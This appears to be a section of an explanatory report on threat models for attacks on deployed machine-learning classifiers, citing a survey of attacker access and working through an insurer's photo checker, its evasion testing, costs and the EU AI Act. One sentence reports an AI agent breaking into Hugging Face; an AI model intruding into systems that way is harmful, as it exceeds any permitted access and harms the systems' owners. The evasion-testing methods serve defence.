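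An attacker can be dangerous without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who runs nearly the same search as GCG but picks the candidate changes at random. The argument about costs dates from 2022, when a person had to write and run the attack. AI agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face may make that cheaper.

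The best figures on how often attackers could get each kind of access come from Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry, about half of them at companies that already had models in use. The table shows what outsiders could access.

| | Closed to outsiders | Open to outsiders |
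|---|---|---|
| Training data | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| The model itself | 75.5% | 7.7% |
| Submitting inputs | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| Seeing outputs | 37.0% | 49.1% |

In 4.1% of cases, outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it. In 34.6%, they could attack it through the portal without having the model. In another 7.4%, they could submit inputs but not see the outputs, so an attacker could only guess or try attacks built on another model. The remaining participants limited access in other ways or did not answer.

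Query limits tended to be either strict or absent. About 16% of participants allowed fewer than 100 queries, another 16% set no limit, and only 13% set a limit in between. Grosse and colleagues concluded that research assumed attackers could make too many queries, since only two of the published attacks they compared needed fewer than 100. Newer attacks such as DPAttack often need fewer than 100.

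The survey probably understates how much attackers can get, because it covered only the access that owners allow and left out theft. Nearly half of the participants (48.1%) had fine-tuned a model made by someone else, and the original may be public. Most participants worked for companies in Europe or North America, and the researchers put the margin of error at about six percentage points.

They also found no link between how much the participants knew about security and how much access they gave. Many owners may not have thought about attacks when they decided how much access to give. Given these figures, most owners should look at the portal first, unless leaked weights would do far more harm than a successful query attack.

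### An insurer's photo checker

Suppose a car insurer lets customers upload photographs of damage through a web portal. A model scores each photograph from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be genuine, and the portal shows the customer this score. The insurer automatically pays small claims if the photograph scores above 80. Its engineers built the model by fine-tuning a public image network on the insurer's old claim photographs and a public collection of photographs of damaged cars. A fraudster wants an edited photograph to score above 80.

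The insurer should begin by listing what an attacker already has. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, provide a checklist of 15 components to protect, from the data store to the program that monitors the finished model, and 11 kinds of access that an attacker might have. They note that ordinary security tools treat a file of training data like any other file, although someone who changes it can change the model's decisions. For this insurer, the list might read:

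- Anyone can download the base network, which may be all a fraudster needs if the engineers retrained only its last layers.
- Anyone can download the public part of the training data and use it to train a surrogate.
- Repair shops, assessors and software suppliers may have copies of the old claim photographs.
- Every customer can see the score.
- The insurer and its cloud provider hold the fine-tuned weights, which are the only part that outsiders would have to steal.

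Next, the insurer tests the model as if the fraudster had those weights. It runs gradient attacks that push edited photographs above 80, accounting for the resizing and compression that the portal applies to every upload. It adds a label-only attack to check for a hidden gradient. It also tries changes that no budget ε covers, such as blurring the photograph, cropping it or photographing it on a screen. A fraudster's picture only has to look right if an employee opens it, and evidence from phishing suggests that crude tricks are the most likely.

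The testers then count how many submissions it takes to get the first success through the portal. They do this without a surrogate, with one built from the public network and public pictures, and with one trained on all the training data, to see what a leak of that data would change.

The insurer should find out how many photographs get through within the number of submissions it plans to allow, rather than the average number an attack needs. Suya and colleagues' combined attack on CIFAR-10 took an average of 276 queries, but 64% of the pictures needed only one. The insurer also has to test enough photographs, because even if none of 200 gets through, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% (0.985²⁰⁰ is about 5%).

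The insurer can use these results to compare measures by cost and effect. Suppose it receives 50,000 honest photographs and 400 fraudulent ones a year, and loses €1,200 each time a fraud succeeds. The first package of measures hides the score and limits each claim to three photographs, which costs €30,000 a year in extra customer support. The second adds adversarial training. If this makes the model wrongly reject another 8% of honest photographs, employees have to check 4,000 more claims, at €25 each. These figures and the success rates in the table are made up.

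| Measures | Frauds that succeed, weights secret | Yearly cost and losses | Frauds that succeed, weights leaked | Yearly cost and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | €432,000 | 95% | €456,000 |
| Hidden score, three photographs | 25% | €150,000 | 95% | €486,000 |
| The same, plus adversarial training | 10% | €178,000 | 35% | €298,000 |

Hiding the score and limiting submissions is clearly worth the money while the weights are secret, and useless once they leak. Adversarial training costs €28,000 a year more than it saves while they are secret, but saves €188,000 in a year when fraudsters have them. If q is the chance that they have them in a given year, it pays for itself when

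188,000 × q > 28,000 × (1 − q)

or when q is above about 13%. If the insurer thinks a leak is less likely than that, it should spend the money elsewhere, for example on having employees inspect a random tenth of the automatic payments.

The inputs to such a calculation are uncertain. A fraudster with the weights can retake and edit a photograph at home until the attack works, so 35% may be too low. Nobody can measure q well either. Bitton and colleagues had security experts compare the attributes of attacks, then used a standard ranking method to turn their judgements into severity scores. This method makes the experts' opinions consistent with each other, but the scores still rest on opinion.

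Unlike a website that anyone can join, the insurer knows its customers' names and bank accounts, so a fraudster can't easily open a hundred accounts and may be prosecuted for a failed attempt. The insurer should therefore count suspicious photographs per customer and delay payment for a day or two. Protecting the weights against criminal groups and insiders (level 3 on RAND's scale) seems a reasonable aim, since few states would try to steal a claims checker.

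The insurer also needs a plan for a leak before one happens. Its engineers can train a reserve model from a different base network, partly on photographs that they keep apart from the rest. They then prepare attacks on the current model and measure how many also fool the reserve. If most of them do, switching to it after a leak will achieve little, and the insurer should plan to have employees check more claims instead.

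The insurer should keep the original file of every photograph behind a claim it has paid. After a leak, it can run the last year's photographs through the reserve model and look at those that the old model accepted but the reserve rejects. A photograph prepared to fool the old model has a good chance of being among them. Some of the others will be ordinary disagreements between the models, and attacks that fool both won't show up.

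### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. High-risk systems are mainly those listed in Annex III, such as systems that sort job applicants, and those that serve as safety components of products. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, poisoning of the training data or of pre-trained components, and attacks on confidentiality.

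The Act doesn't specify how many attacked inputs a model must get right, but it requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity the provider has tested. A customer can then at least ask what the testers assumed the attacker knew. Grosse and colleagues consider the words "where appropriate" essential, because access differs so much between systems that not every attack is possible on every system.

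These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the Portuguese law firm VdA, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028.

The photo checker probably falls outside them. Annex III's entry on insurance covers systems that assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, not systems that check car claims. If the same company used a model to price health insurance, that model would have to meet Article 15 by December 2027.
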